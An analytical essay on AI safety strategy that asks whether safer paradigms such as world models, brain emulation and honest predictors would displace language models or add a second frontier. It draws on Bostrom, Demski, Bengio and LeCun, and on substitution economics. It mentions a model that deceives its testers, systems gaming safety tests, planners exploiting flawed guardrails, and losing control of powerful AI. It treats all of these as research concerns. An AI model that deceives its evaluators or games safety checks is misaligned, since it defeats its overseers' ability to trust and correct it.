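# When a safer AI paradigm adds a second frontier instead of replacing language models

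## What it means for a new AI paradigm to add to the old one

A paradigm in AI is a general way of building systems, with its own training method, architecture and research community. In 2026, nearly all the leading systems belong to one paradigm, the scaled language model. Developers train a very large neural network to predict text, then train it further with reinforcement learning, in which the network attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. The finished system's dispositions come from this training rather than from aims that anyone wrote down, and they are stored in billions of numbers that researchers can only partly read. A system that behaves well in tests may behave differently in use. Some safety researchers conclude that they would do better to build powerful AI another way than to keep repairing this one.

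Most of the candidates discussed here belong to one of three families. A *world model*, learned from data or written by people, predicts how an environment changes, including in response to actions. It may help with safety because prediction can stay separate from choice, so people could review a plan's likely consequences before any system carries it out. *Brain-like learning* covers methods that copy the learning algorithms or innate drives of animal brains. Its proponents hope to understand in advance what would motivate such a system, and perhaps to give it something like human sociability. A *formal agent* is an AI agent whose reasoning or behaviour is specified mathematically, so people can prove things about it, for instance that under stated assumptions it will never take a certain kind of action.

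The plan behind this work is a version of differential technological development, an older strategy of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in a 2002 paper. As *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) reports, he defined it as an attempt to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up helpful ones, above all those that make other technologies less hazardous. The practice is much older. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* begins with the Mohists of ancient China, who tried to make aggressive war impractical by spreading knowledge of how to defend a city.

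The hope for a safer AI paradigm is that it will displace the dangerous one. Displacement matters more for AI than in textbook cases such as vaccines, which protect the vaccinated even while the germ is still circulating. An AI system that reliably tells the truth does nothing about a rival system that lies, unless people stop using the rival or use the truthful system to monitor it.

Nielsen doubts that anyone can sort technologies into protective and dangerous ones with much confidence. A country with a missile shield, for example, may feel freer to strike first, even though the shield looks defensive. Bostrom's 2002 paper listed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies worth speeding up, because it would help against runaway nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would classify it as protective today. A safer AI paradigm is also hard to classify,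 because whether it is protective depends on what developers do with it once it works.

### Four ways a working alternative can turn out

Suppose the alternative does roughly what its inventors said it would. Language models still have a frontier, meaning the most capable systems their paradigm has produced and the effort to push them further. The alternative's technical success doesn't determine what happens to that frontier.

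The outcome everyone hopes for is *replacement*, in which developers leave language models for the alternative. Fields do sometimes switch like this. Until 2012 most researchers in computer vision designed by hand the features that a program should look for in an image. That year a deep neural network won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and within a few years hardly anyone competitive was still doing it the old way. (They switched because the networks were more accurate. Safety had nothing to do with it.)

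Developers may instead combine the alternative with language models. In a *hybrid that keeps the safety property*, the combined system is safer than the language model alone. For example, a language model can write mathematical proofs while a separate program checks every step. A faulty proof fails the check no matter how unreliable the model is. This guarantee still holds in the combined system, but it covers only proofs, not anything else the model might do.

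A *hybrid that keeps only the capability* merges the two paradigms in the same way but leaves out what made the new one safer. For example, a team might build an accurate world model so that people can inspect the forecast results of an agent's plans. A laboratory then uses the world model to let a language-model agent rehearse a task a million times before trying it for real, but leaves out the inspection because it would slow the agent down. The agent is now more capable than before and no easier to oversee. A hybrid that includes the safety check can also become this kind if its developer switches the check off to meet a deadline.

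Finally, the alternative may become a *separate second frontier*, a new line of risky progress, while language model development continues as before. For example, a group might work out how the brain learns so much from so few examples, intending to pair the learning method with human-like social instincts. If the group finishes the learning method first, robotics firms and their investors might adopt it without the instincts, hire the people who understand it and start competing with one another. Regulators and safety researchers would then have two kinds of dangerous system to deal with, and the methods they developed for language models may not work on the new kind.

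There are two further ways to measure the damage. *Spillover* is a gain in general capability that results from safety work. *Counterfactual acceleration* is how much sooner a capability arrives than it would have without a given piece of work. One can be large while the other is small. For example, if a safety group publishes a powerful learning algorithm that a commercial laboratory would have found a month later, the spillover is large but the acceleration is one month.

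### Bostrom's argument about brain emulation

Bostrom worked through an early version of this problem in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014), with whole brain emulation as the safer alternative. Whole brain emulation means making a working digital copy of a particular person's brain. In an article for The Conversation the same year, Bostrom described how this might work. Researchers would preserve a brain, cut it into thin slices, photograph the slices under microscopes, use software to reconstruct the map of connections, combine the map with models of how each type of neuron behaves, and run the result on a large computer. This would take very advanced equipment but no deep new theory. A faithful enough copy would keep the original's beliefs, desires and personality, so emulation looked like a way to get a powerful artificial mind that already had human values.

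The first step of the argument is that research on emulation would produce other things along the way. Bostrom expected a crude emulation, a distorted and only roughly human mind, to become possible before a faithful one. Even before that, the research would "probably spill over into neuromorphic AI", meaning AI that borrows some of the brain's principles without reproducing it in biological detail. Someone building a useful machine can stop after finding a few good principles and fill in the rest with ordinary engineering, whereas someone making a faithful copy has to get everything right. Bostrom calls this kind of link technology coupling, where work on one technology tends to bring about another, whether or not anyone wants it.

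Bostrom thought it would be bad to develop neuromorphic AI, because designers who copy pieces of the brain can succeed without understanding why those pieces work. He preferred a mathematical approach, which would require designers to understand what they were building and might let them prove theorems about how it would behave.

Next, suppose that the researchers avoid the trap and get true emulations. Would these be safer than synthetic AI, that is, AI that people design without copying a brain? *Superintelligence 27*, a summary of this part of the chapter for an online reading group, lists three supposed advantages and Bostrom's reservations about each:

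- People already know how human minds perform. But they know much less about how a modified emulation would behave, and designers can build synthetic AI with the aim of making it understandable.
- Emulations would inherit human values. But that may take a more faithful copy than it takes to make an emulation that is good at paid work, and human nature is not obviously a template to be proud of.
- The climb from human-level to far greater ability might be slower, leaving more time for control. The reasons for expecting this are unclear, though, and a slower climb makes it likelier that many competing powers emerge instead of one, which Bostrom thought bad.

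The point about values bears most directly on today's alternatives. If an emulation needs less fidelity to be useful than to be humane, there will be a period when it is worth selling but not yet safe. Emulation can then produce capability without the safety property, even if no outside laboratory strips the safety out.

Synthetic AI would not have the limits that emulations inherit from the brain's design, so somebody would eventually build it even if emulations came first. The world would then go through a second dangerous transition after the one to emulations. If synthetic AI had come first, there would have been only one.

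Bostrom did see reasons why the second transition might be easier with emulations around. They would already be numerous and fast, so new AI would outstrip them by less than it would outstrip ordinary humans, and a system is probably easier to control when its controllers are closer to it in ability. Emulations cleverer than any living person might also think the problem through better. And the group that led in emulation could extend its lead, then develop synthetic AI without close rivals. Bostrom concluded that emulation probably lowers the risk of the first transition, but that its effect on the total risk of both is unclear.

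A little arithmetic shows what the verdict turns on. Let *a* be the chance of catastrophe if synthetic AI comes first, *e* the chance of catastrophe in the transition to emulations, and *b* the chance of catastrophe in the later transition to synthetic AI, with emulations there to help. Going through emulation is safer when

*e* + (1 − *e*) × *b* < *a*.

With invented figures of 30% for *a*, 5% for *e* and 15% for *b*, the emulation route carries a total risk of about 19%, well below the 30% risk of going direct. If *b* is instead 28%, so that emulations help only slightly, the total is nearly 32%, which is worse than going direct. Coupling weakens even the favourable case. If neuromorphic AI would carry a 50% risk, pushing for the 19% route lowers the total risk only if the chance that it yields neuromorphic AI instead is below about 35%. Nobody knows any of these numbers, but the structure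 is enough to show that promoting an alternative can be a mistake even when it is much safer than the technology it was meant to forestall.

Bostrom left the question open and set out what one would have to believe to favour promoting emulation. As *Superintelligence 27* gives the list, the case improves:

- the more pessimistic one is that humans can solve the control problem, the problem of making a superintelligent system do what its makers intend;
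- the less one worries about neuromorphic AI, a second transition and a world of many competing powers;
- if one expects emulation and synthetic AI to arrive close together;
- if one would like superintelligence to come neither very early nor very late.

The condition about timing has held up least well. Extra effort can change which of two technologies arrives first only if both are almost equally close, and in 2026 they are far apart. Language models do a growing share of skilled work, while nobody has emulated the brain of a mouse. The list also rests on an impersonal view, on which future people count as much as present ones. Anyone who cares mainly about people alive now has a reason to want all of these technologies sooner, because they might save people who would otherwise die this century.

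*Superintelligence 27* warns that the chapter strings together many detailed lines of reasoning and that such arguments can be brittle. That seems fair to the finer points, such as whether emulations would improve slowly, but the two main ideas rest on much weaker assumptions. Coupling requires only that a half-finished safe technology be useful to people who do not care about its safety. The second transition requires only that the dangerous technology still be worth building once the safe one exists.

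Both ideas apply to the present alternatives, but the timing differs. Bostrom was considering a safer technology that would arrive before the dangerous one and might help people prepare for it. World models, brain-like learning and formal agents would mature after language models have become powerful. Any risk from these new systems would therefore add to the existing danger from the start, unless they displace language models or help control them.

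### The case for emulation first

Bostrom's doubts went against a common opinion among people who worried about AI at the time. Salamon's *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* reports an informal poll at a 2009 workshop in which the vast majority thought emulation would allow a safer route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across the board. An informal poll of enthusiasts is weak evidence, but Salamon also gave reasons. Psychologists already know a good deal about choosing trustworthy people and designing institutions for them. Emulations, being software, could also run fast and in many copies, which would make it easier to monitor later and stranger systems. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon granted that a world of emulations would not be stable, but proposed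 using it as a base for work on safe AGI.

In *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, Eth (2017) agreed with Bostrom that neuromorphic AI is the worst option, and drew expected safety as a J-shaped curve. As a system becomes more like a human brain, expected safety first falls because the system gets messier and harder to align with chosen values. It rises above its starting point only when the likeness is nearly complete, because the system then also has compassion and other human values.

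Eth accepted that the second transition, from emulations to synthetic AI, would be the more dangerous one, and argued that this is why emulations should come first. The move to emulations leaves more room for mistakes because brains tolerate small errors, psychiatrists know how to screen for antisocial tendencies, and one more mind of human ability is unlikely to take over the world when none of the existing seven billion has. The emulations could then work on the harder problem. Eth cited the economist Robin Hanson's estimate that they might generally think about 1,000 times faster than people, which would also let them supply far more of the feedback from which an AI could learn human values. Eth reasoned that if a team of carefully chosen, very fast minds could not build synthetic AI safely, ordinary humans would be even less likely to manage it. In terms of the arithmetic above, Eth expected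 *b* to be much smaller than *a*. Eth also noted Hanson's opposing point that a world of emulations might be fiercely competitive, and that firms racing one another might treat safeguards as optional.

This is a decent answer to the second transition. Coupling is harder to answer because, on Eth's own curve, research towards emulation begins with systems that are not much like a brain and has to cross the bottom of the J to reach the safe end. Eth dealt with this partly by stipulation, recommending faster work on emulation only where it does not raise the chance that neuromorphic AI comes first, and partly by proposing a way to meet that condition. Much of the brain's information processing happens inside cells and synapses, at the scale of nanometres, and Eth held that nobody could copy it faithfully without nanoscale probes that record from living tissue. Builders of neuromorphic AI could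 probably manage without the probes by inventing their own algorithms wherever the biology was unclear. So a funder should speed up work on the probes, because only emulation strictly needs them.

Eth conceded that the probes would also help neuromorphic AI arrive sooner relative to synthetic AI, but argued that emulation and neuromorphic AI draw on much the same science and would probably arrive at around the same time, whereas synthetic AI might come much earlier or much later. Speeding up both emulation and neuromorphic AI by a few years is therefore more likely to change which of the two comes first than to put neuromorphic AI ahead of synthetic AI.

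The proposal depends on the probes being indispensable for emulation. Anders Sandberg and Bostrom had argued in 2008 that automated slicing and scanning, together with laboratory experiments on neurons, might be enough. If they were right, the probes are just another neuroscience tool, and one that would be very useful to neuromorphic designers because it reveals how neural circuits work. Looking for an ingredient that only the safe version needs is still a sensible way to choose projects, but a funder has to know in advance what the dangerous version can do without, and the people trying to build that version are best placed to find out.

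## What would make laboratories switch

A safer paradigm can replace language models only if companies redirect the researchers, chips and money they now use to make those models more powerful. They might do so because the alternative earns more, because their own staff become frightened of what they are building, or because a government forces them to. Anyone assessing a project should first find out which of these reasons it relies on. If nobody can say, it is sensible to assume that the project will add a second frontier.

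### Making it cheaper to act on a warning

Abram Demski, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, made a case in 2025 that relies mostly on fear. Demski wanted people to develop safer AI technology so that the leading laboratories would have something to switch to. That would make it easier for them to take signs of misalignment (a system pursuing aims its makers did not intend) seriously.

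Suppose a laboratory's tests show that its newest model deceives its testers. The company can withdraw the model and lose customers, or it can patch the visible fault and keep selling it. Its managers then have a strong motive to dismiss the result as a quirk of the test. If they could sell a comparable system built another way, they would lose less business by withdrawing the model, and so have less reason to dismiss the evidence.

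Switching pays when *p* × *D* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the extra chance of disaster that managers think they run by continuing, *D* is what the disaster would cost the company, and *C* is what switching would cost. If *D* is 100 and *C* is 60, managers will switch only if they think continuing adds more than a 60% chance of disaster. If an alternative lowers *C* to 10, anything above 10% is enough. The alternative can therefore help even if it is somewhat worse than language models, as long as it lowers *C* enough for managers to act on a warning they would otherwise ignore.

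*D* counts only the company's own losses, but most of the harm from a really bad AI accident would fall on other people. A company left to itself will therefore switch later than it should, even if it judges *p* correctly. Laws that make developers pay for more of the harm they cause would raise *D* and make developers more likely to use the same alternative.

Demski saw several routes to a safer technology, from small changes in current systems to a theory invented from scratch. Infra-Bayesianism falls somewhere between these. It is an existing mathematical theory of how an agent should act when it cannot assign a single probability to each outcome, but nobody has built a large system on it. The route that deserves the most effort depends partly on how much time is left.

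Demski suggested persuading laboratories by starting from the published demonstrations of unsafe behaviour in current models and building a "counter-demo", a system that does better on several of the same measures without having gamed them. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because a developer who knows the test can train a model to pass it without changing how it behaves elsewhere. A good counter-demo would be evidence that the safety is real, but much weaker evidence about *C*, because a small system can be very honest and still be useless to a large system's customers.

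Demski's other priority was to make AI less like an independent agent. Developers would stop rewarding models directly for the results of long chains of activity, and would design products as extensions of the user, such as an autocomplete that helps people write down their own thoughts. These tools would not have to outperform agents at the work agents do. But customers who want the whole job done would presumably keep buying agents, so the tools seem unlikely to draw much effort away from agents unless agents become frightening or illegal.

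### Whether the alternative could compete

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, was sceptical of steering the field away from AI agents and modern generative AI towards something safer: "Seems really hard to make this competitive enough". Greenblatt argued that it is very difficult to deliberately make the eventual paradigm both quite different and safer, and that other approaches to safety help a lot and are more likely to be feasible. Greenblatt did not claim that powerful AI would come from the simplest continuation of present methods.

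One participant agreed and asked whether people had ever set out to develop a safer technology on a different principle, slightly less competitive than the harmful one, and succeeded in displacing the harmful one. Plastic billiard balls spared elephants, but they replaced ivory ones because plastic was far cheaper. Solar power looked like the best candidate, yet it supplied only a small share of the world's energy, and it was unclear how much of its progress was due to deliberate policy. Another participant pointed to the European Union, where renewables had reached about 40%. The first participant replied that this figure was for electricity, which is only part of energy use.

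Others thought the request was too narrow. They argued that governments often trade some performance for safety, and that societies have given up leaded petrol, asbestos and CFCs (the refrigerant gases that damaged the ozone layer). These are fair examples, but they mostly show governments forcing a switch once the harm was known, and are weak evidence that companies would switch on their own. They also suggest that a ban is easier to pass when a usable substitute exists, which would be a reason to develop a substitute for language models even if Greenblatt is right about the market.

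A more hopeful reply drew on the history of explosives. Early chemists knew only one or two kinds, and desperate armies used them even when they were unstable. As chemistry advanced, people found explosives that were both stable and powerful, so nobody had to sacrifice anything to use them. AI might go the same way if researchers can invent enough different ways of building it. The reply included the caveat that AI may not allow the necessary trial and error. An army can lose an ammunition store and carry on, but a civilisation that loses control of its first very powerful AI may not get to try a second kind.

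The need to compete also affects what the alternative turns into. One participant expected that any version of infra-Bayesianism able to compete with language models would end up as a change to how developers train language-model agents, for example one that makes an agent more cautious when it is unsure, and that few of the mathematical results would carry over. Another participant thought this unimaginative and suggested an architecture close to current ones that plans with an explicit model of consequences, but conceded that the idea was very speculative. In either case, the quickest way to make an alternative competitive is to build it out of language models, so the pressure Greenblatt describes tends to produce hybrids.

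The other difficulty is time. One participant thought it at least 80% likely that language models, with some additions, would reach human-level AI within about five years, which would leave almost no time to start again. Vladimir Nesov (2025) answers this concern in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, which grew out of a reply to Demski. He argues that AI systems will soon do much of the research themselves, and that even a very incomplete human agenda would give them a definite direction. Without one, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study.

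This answer works better for theory than for a plan to change what laboratories do. A frightened company can adopt an alternative that is nearly ready and already backed by safety researchers, but it can't adopt a half-formed idea that an AI still has to elaborate. Nesov responded that AI help could quickly change how ready an idea is, and that no human group will have a complete substitute for the largest language models ready anyway. That was a guess about the future, made in 2025. By late 2026 AI systems do a growing share of research, which supports Nesov's argument, but they also help the people improving language models, who have far more computing power.

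### Why the leading companies stay with their recipe

The deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio has tried to persuade laboratories to adopt an alternative and has some idea why they have not. His non-profit, LawZero, is developing Scientist AI, a system trained to estimate what is true instead of imitating or pleasing people. In an interview recorded in April 2026, Bengio told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that Scientist AI might be more capable than present models as well as more honest. Wiblin doubted this, because companies would surely be investing heavily in the idea if it were true.

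Bengio gave two reasons why companies had not switched. They did not really understand the proposal, which was partly his own fault because he had not yet published the mathematics. Competition had also made them so anxious about short-term survival that they focused entirely on small changes to the current recipe. A different recipe would require people and new code as well as money. Bengio said the companies had the money but lacked the mental focus.

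Another possible explanation is that some laboratories have looked at the idea and don't expect it to work. Bengio's account rests on private conversations with people inside the companies, and as the idea's inventor, he is not the best judge of why others ignore it. To help distinguish between these explanations, LawZero's planned experiments should be useful. It intends to train small models from scratch on the new objective and compare them with ordinary models of the same size, trained on the same data. If the new models clearly perform better and the companies still don't act, inattention and competitive pressure will become much more plausible reasons.

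If Bengio is right, making the alternative cheaper will not be enough to make the leading companies switch, because they could already afford to try it. If a leading company moves a fifth of its staff to an unproven method and the method fails, it loses its lead to a rival.

That fifth was Wiblin's example, and it led to the suggestion that a company already losing the race might be more interested. To use invented numbers, a company with a 2% chance of catching up by ordinary means loses very little if it tries something with a 10% chance, while a company with an even chance of staying ahead would be foolish to take the same bet. Bengio called the idea plausible, though neither named a company that might do it. He also sees an opening for middle powers such as Canada and Britain, which could try to overtake the leading laboratories by making safety their selling point.

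A company that is behind, however, wants a way to leap ahead, so it has a reason to care about the alternative's capability. If its bet fails, the language-model frontier is unaffected. If it succeeds, the leaders can no longer treat the new method as a distraction, and they will copy whatever they think gave their rival the advantage. Bengio hopes that safety and capability have the same cause, because a model that learns what is true and why should cope better with unfamiliar situations. In that case, the leaders could not copy the performance without the safety. If they could copy one without the other, an outsider's success could easily start a second frontier.

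One reader of Wiblin's interview also doubted that the design could compete, and gave the example of two armies with superhuman AI, one of which asks its system where to aim while the other gives its system a gun. The second army has an obvious advantage even if the first army's system knows more. Businesses that consult an honest AI adviser might similarly lose to businesses run entirely by AI systems. Bengio had said in the interview that the design can be extended to cover agents, but the reader did not see how an agent built on prediction alone could do as well as one trained directly by reinforcement learning. Another reader thought the proposal more promising in a world that had first banned the most dangerous kinds of AI, since developers would then converge on the safe kind.

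Money limits how far an outsider can go without a company. LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists by the time of the interview and hoped to reach hundreds of millions with government support, but a full-scale model would cost billions. Demski had argued that, unlike with most technologies, people know roughly what an AI experiment of a given size costs, so a strong enough case for safety might raise the money needed. That applies to a single training run, but a laboratory that wants to stay competitive has to keep paying for new ones.

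### What a cheaper alternative does to language-model effort

Safety researchers who work on an alternative and publish what they learn make it cheaper for laboratories to use. It seems natural to expect laboratories to do less with language models as a result, but they may do more. Economists have a standard formula for this kind of problem, in which a firm makes a product from two inputs and one of them gets cheaper:

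percentage change in *L* = *s*<sub>N</sub> × (σ − ε) × percentage change in the cost of *N*.

Applied to AI, the symbols mean the following:

- *L* is the amount of language-model effort and *N* the amount of effort on the alternative. Together they produce capability, which customers buy.
- *s*<sub>N</sub> is *N*'s share of all spending on the two.
- σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how readily developers can use one input in place of the other. If *N* becomes 1% cheaper relative to *L*, and developers keep the amount of capability the same, the ratio of *N* to *L* rises by about σ percent.
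- ε (epsilon) is the size of the elasticity of demand for capability. If capability becomes 1% cheaper, customers buy about ε percent more of it.

*The Demand for Labor in the Long Run* (Hamermesh, 1984) gives the formula for labour and capital. Angrist's lecture notes, *Notes on Labor Demand* (2017), also give it and separate the response into a substitution effect and a scale effect. Both effects are easy to follow with numbers.

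Suppose *N* accounts for a tenth of spending and its cost falls by 10%, and take the invented values σ = 2 and ε = 3. If developers kept producing the same amount of capability, the substitution effect would raise the ratio of *N* to *L* by about 20%. Nearly all of the change would be in *N*, the smaller input, which would rise by 18% while *L* fell by 2%. But a 10% saving on a tenth of spending also makes capability 1% cheaper, so customers buy 3% more, and developers need about 3% more of both inputs to supply them. With this scale effect included, language-model effort ends up 1% higher than before, even though developers now use the alternative for some of the work.

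With σ = 4 and ε = 1.5, substitution wins and language-model effort falls by 2.5%.

| Effect of a 10% fall in *N*'s cost | σ = 2, ε = 3 | σ = 4, ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in *L* from substitution | −2% | −4% |
| Change in *L* from extra demand | +3% | +1.5% |
| Net change in *L* | +1% | −2.5% |
| Net change in *N* | +21% | +37.5% |

Whether language-model effort rises or falls depends only on whether σ is larger than ε. The spending share sets the size of the change. For an alternative with 1% of spending, the two results shrink to a rise of 0.1% and a fall of 0.25%, so even a promising alternative hardly affects language-model effort in its early years. The alternative grows a great deal in both columns, which matters if it has dangers of its own.

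Nobody seems to have measured σ or ε for AI paradigms, but an assessor can still form a view of them. An alternative that does the language model's whole job has a high σ, because a customer could swap one for the other. A simulator that helps a language-model agent practise has a low σ, because developers would want to use both together. ε is probably not small, because people find new uses for AI when it gets cheaper, and laboratories in a race have a strong incentive to put their savings into a stronger model.

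The formula assumes that firms minimise their costs and that doubling both inputs doubles the output. It also assumes perfect competition, so that savings reach customers as lower prices, and a long run in which firms can buy as much of either input as they want at the going rate. Frontier AI doesn't fit these assumptions well, because a few companies dominate it and compete for scarce chips and researchers. Scarcity could help the bet, since a researcher who leaves to work on the alternative may be hard to replace. The long-run formula also leaves out the anxiety that Bengio describes, which makes switching harder. Finally, *L* measures effort, but the danger may come mainly from the most capable system, which a 2.5% cut in effort would barely delay.

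The formula is also accurate only for small changes. Chirinko and Mallick (2006) point out in *The Elasticity of Derived Demand, Factor Substitution and Product Demand* that spending shares change with prices unless σ equals 1, and they derive an exact demand equation for constant σ. With the invented values, a 10% fall in *N*'s cost raises *L* by 1.1% in the first case and lowers it by 3% in the second, close to the simple formula's answers. If *N*'s cost halves, *L* rises by 10% in the first case. In the second it falls by about 36%, far more than the 12.5% the simple formula predicts, because the alternative's share of spending grows from a tenth to nearly half. An alternative that is a good substitute can therefore look ineffective for years and then displace a lot of *L* quite suddenly, while one that mainly stimulates demand makes the problem worse by raising *L* further as it gets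 cheaper.

Energy offers some empirical evidence on displacement, and it is discouraging. York (2012), in *Do alternative energy sources displace fossil fuels?*, studied up to 132 nations between 1960 and 2009, controlling for national income and in some models for urbanisation, manufacturing and the age of the population. Full displacement would mean one unit less of fossil energy for each extra unit of non-fossil energy, but York found a reduction of only 0.13 to 0.22 of a unit for energy as a whole and 0.08 to 0.09 for electricity. Nuclear power displaced the most, while wind, solar and other non-hydro renewables had no detectable effect, though they were then too small a part of the supply to judge. York attributed the weak displacement partly to existing infrastructure and the power of the fossil-fuel industry. Sikirica (2024), in *Where are Fossil Fuels Displaced by Alternatives?*,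 extended the period to 2021 with 146 nations and still found only partial displacement worldwide. These are averages over decades in which few governments were trying to cut fossil fuels, and most of the period came before solar power was cheap. Countries whose demand is growing for reasons the controls miss will also build more of every energy source, which makes displacement look weaker than it is. Even so, in the second column of the table each extra unit of *N* displaces 0.6 of a unit of *L*, measured at the original prices, which is generous compared with the energy results.

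### Raising the cost of language models

York concluded that suppressing fossil fuels directly, for instance with a carbon tax, would probably reduce their use much more than adding other sources. The same economics points that way for AI. When the cost of language models themselves rises by 1%, the standard result is that *L* falls by

*s*<sub>N</sub> × σ + (1 − *s*<sub>N</sub>) × ε percent.

When language models become more expensive, both terms lower *L*, so it falls whether σ or ε is larger. With the invented values, a 1% rise in the cost of language models lowers *L* by 2.9% in the first case and 1.75% in the second. Making the alternative 1% cheaper raised *L* by 0.1% in the first case and lowered it by 0.25% in the second. Anything that makes language models more expensive to build or sell would lower *L*, including a tax, liability for accidents or a costly safety test before release.

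Most of that reduction, though, comes from customers buying less AI. In the second case, developers moving to the alternative account for only 0.4 of the 1.75 points. Companies would fight such a measure, and governments would hesitate to impose it.

A safer paradigm can change how much laboratories would lose by giving up language models. Suppose a government banned language models and developers had to rely on the alternative alone. With σ = 4, the exact equation's cost formula makes capability about 2.2 times as expensive. If safety researchers had already halved the alternative's cost, the ban would raise the price by only about 29%. With σ = 2, the same halving lowers the multiple from 10 to 5.5, which is still prohibitive. These figures are only illustrative, and they apply the equation far outside any conditions where someone could check it. But they make Demski's argument look better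 than the voluntary-switching calculation does. A good substitute may draw little effort away from language models by itself and still make a ban, or a decision to heed a warning, far easier to bear.

Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, studied a related combination of pressure and support. In their model, an economy makes its final product from a dirty input and a clean one, and researchers improve whichever is more profitable to work on. If the dirty technology starts well ahead and the two are close substitutes, researchers keep improving the dirty one and its lead grows. Taxes on the dirty input and subsidies for clean research can redirect their work to the clean one. When the inputs are substitutable enough, the intervention can be temporary, because researchers will find it profitable to keep improving the clean technology once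 it has caught up.

They also find that delaying intervention lengthens the eventual transition, and the slow growth that comes with it, because the dirty technology keeps improving in the meantime. The best policy combines a tax with a research subsidy, since a tax used alone would have to be excessively high. Philanthropists who fund alternatives to language models are providing a small research subsidy without a tax, when language models are already far ahead.

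A switch may not require global agreement. In the working-paper version of the model, Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2009) added a second region and found that regulation in the richer one alone might be enough to prevent disaster, again provided that the inputs are close substitutes. A few countries that pushed their own laboratories towards a safer paradigm might therefore lead others to switch, if the result were good enough that nobody wanted the old kind.

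Still, in the model of clean and dirty technologies, improving clean machines does not improve dirty ones. A better world model or learning algorithm, however, might well make a language model more capable. The research subsidy would then partly benefit the technology it was supposed to displace. The size of that benefit depends on how easily developers can combine the new technology with language models.

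## Whether world models and honest predictors can be joined to language models

Developers can train a language model on the objective of an alternative, such as a world model or an honest predictor. The objective is the quantity that training raises or lowers. They can also use the finished alternative as a tool or practice environment for the language model, or run the two systems side by side and have one check the other. Whether the combination keeps the alternative's safety property depends on which part of the alternative produces it.

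### How LeCun's world models work

Yann LeCun, the best-known advocate of world models, left Meta in late 2025 after about 12 years as its chief AI scientist. According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), his start-up, AMI Labs, is betting $1.03 billion against large language models, roughly thirty times what LawZero had raised by April 2026. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reported that LeCun considers language models a dead end, partly because they lack foresight. A Chinese overview of the field, *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026), quotes him as saying he can't imagine a real agent that can't predict the effects of its own actions.

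LeCun's design is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Training one on video goes like this:

1. A neural network called the encoder turns what the camera sees now (*x*) into a list of numbers, the representation *s*<sub>x</sub>.
2. An encoder also turns a later moment, or a part of the scene that the designers covered up (*y*), into a representation *s*<sub>y</sub>.
3. Another network, the predictor, guesses *s*<sub>y</sub> from *s*<sub>x</sub>. If a robot acted in between, the predictor also receives the action.
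4. Training adjusts the networks to shrink the error, for example the squared distance between the guess and *s*<sub>y</sub>.

Because the error is a distance between representations rather than images, the encoder can drop unpredictable details. A model that generates video of a windy street has to generate every leaf in a specific position, while a JEPA can ignore the leaves and track the cars. AMI Labs says it takes this approach because much of the data from real sensors is unpredictable and generative models handle it badly. But an encoder that turned every scene into the same numbers would make its representations perfectly predictable but uninformative, so designers have to add something that keeps the representations varied.

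A trained JEPA can predict but does not yet act. To make it act, developers add a planner, which tries out many sequences of actions inside the model and picks the one with the lowest value of

distance from the goal + λ × predicted violation of the guardrails,

where λ sets how much the violations count. Suppose a robot has to fetch a bottle from a table with a glass on it. Reaching straight across takes 4 seconds and carries a 5% chance of knocking the glass over, while going round takes 7 seconds and carries a 0.1% chance. If the planner counts seconds and adds one for each percentage point of risk, the direct route costs 9 and the detour 7.1, so the robot goes round.

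LeCun calls planners controllable by design because their behaviour comes from objectives that people wrote and can change. Developers who dislike a language model's behaviour have to train it again and hope the behaviour improves. AMI Labs lists "controllable and safe" among the properties of the systems it is building, and describes them as planning subject to safety guardrails.

The argument works best where people can measure what they want to avoid. In industrial process control, one of AMI Labs' intended applications, a guardrail can be a maximum pressure. But nobody knows how to write "do not deceive anyone" as a formula over a JEPA's representations. Developers would have to train another network to recognise deception, whose judgements would also come from training.

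Search makes any mistakes in the guardrail more dangerous. Suppose the guardrail wrongly passes one harmful plan in a thousand. A planner that considers 100,000 harmful plans will find about 100 that pass, and if these reach the goal faster than the harmless plans, it will choose one of them. Good results on randomly chosen plans are therefore weak evidence that the guardrail will work on the plans a strong search selects. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) remark in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that a definition of harm able to withstand this kind of pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

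The guardrail also depends on the world model's forecasts, so a planner whose model forecasts badly may break its guardrails without predicting that it will. An encoder that discards hard-to-predict details may discard ones that matter, such as the sudden movement of a child. Tech Times reported that preprints from LeCun's circle in late May 2026 contained a proof about the JEPA training target but showed that current models are still brittle.

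### What language models have borrowed from world models

The robot's guardrail is one term in the planner's formula. If a developer sets λ, the weight on that term, to zero, the direct route has the lowest total, 4, and the planner chooses it. The world model, which was the expensive part to train, works as well as before. A laboratory that wants only the world model's capability doesn't need the planner at all.

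LLM-JEPA, which LeCun helped develop in 2025, borrows only the training objective. It treats an English description and the matching computer code as two views of the same thing. LLM-JEPA adds a second error to the usual one for predicting the next word. This is the distance between the code's representation and the representation the model predicts from the description. A survey, *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025), reports significant improvements over ordinary fine-tuning in two families of open models, Llama 3 and Gemma 2. The tests were NL-RX (turning English into search patterns), GSM8K (school mathematics) and Spider (turning questions into database queries). The main limitation is that the method needs naturally paired data, and most text does not come in pairs.

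Others have already built on LLM-JEPA. *ER-JEPA* (Pu, Fan and Lian, 2026) adds a memory of earlier training pairs and retrieves relevant examples from it at each step. It consistently beat LLM-JEPA on the same three tests and on NQ-Open, a set of factual questions. *Semantic Tube Prediction* (2026) uses a JEPA objective to help a language model learn more from each piece of training data. *DLLM-JEPA* (2026) applies the idea to diffusion language models, which fill in masked words across a whole text instead of writing from left to right.

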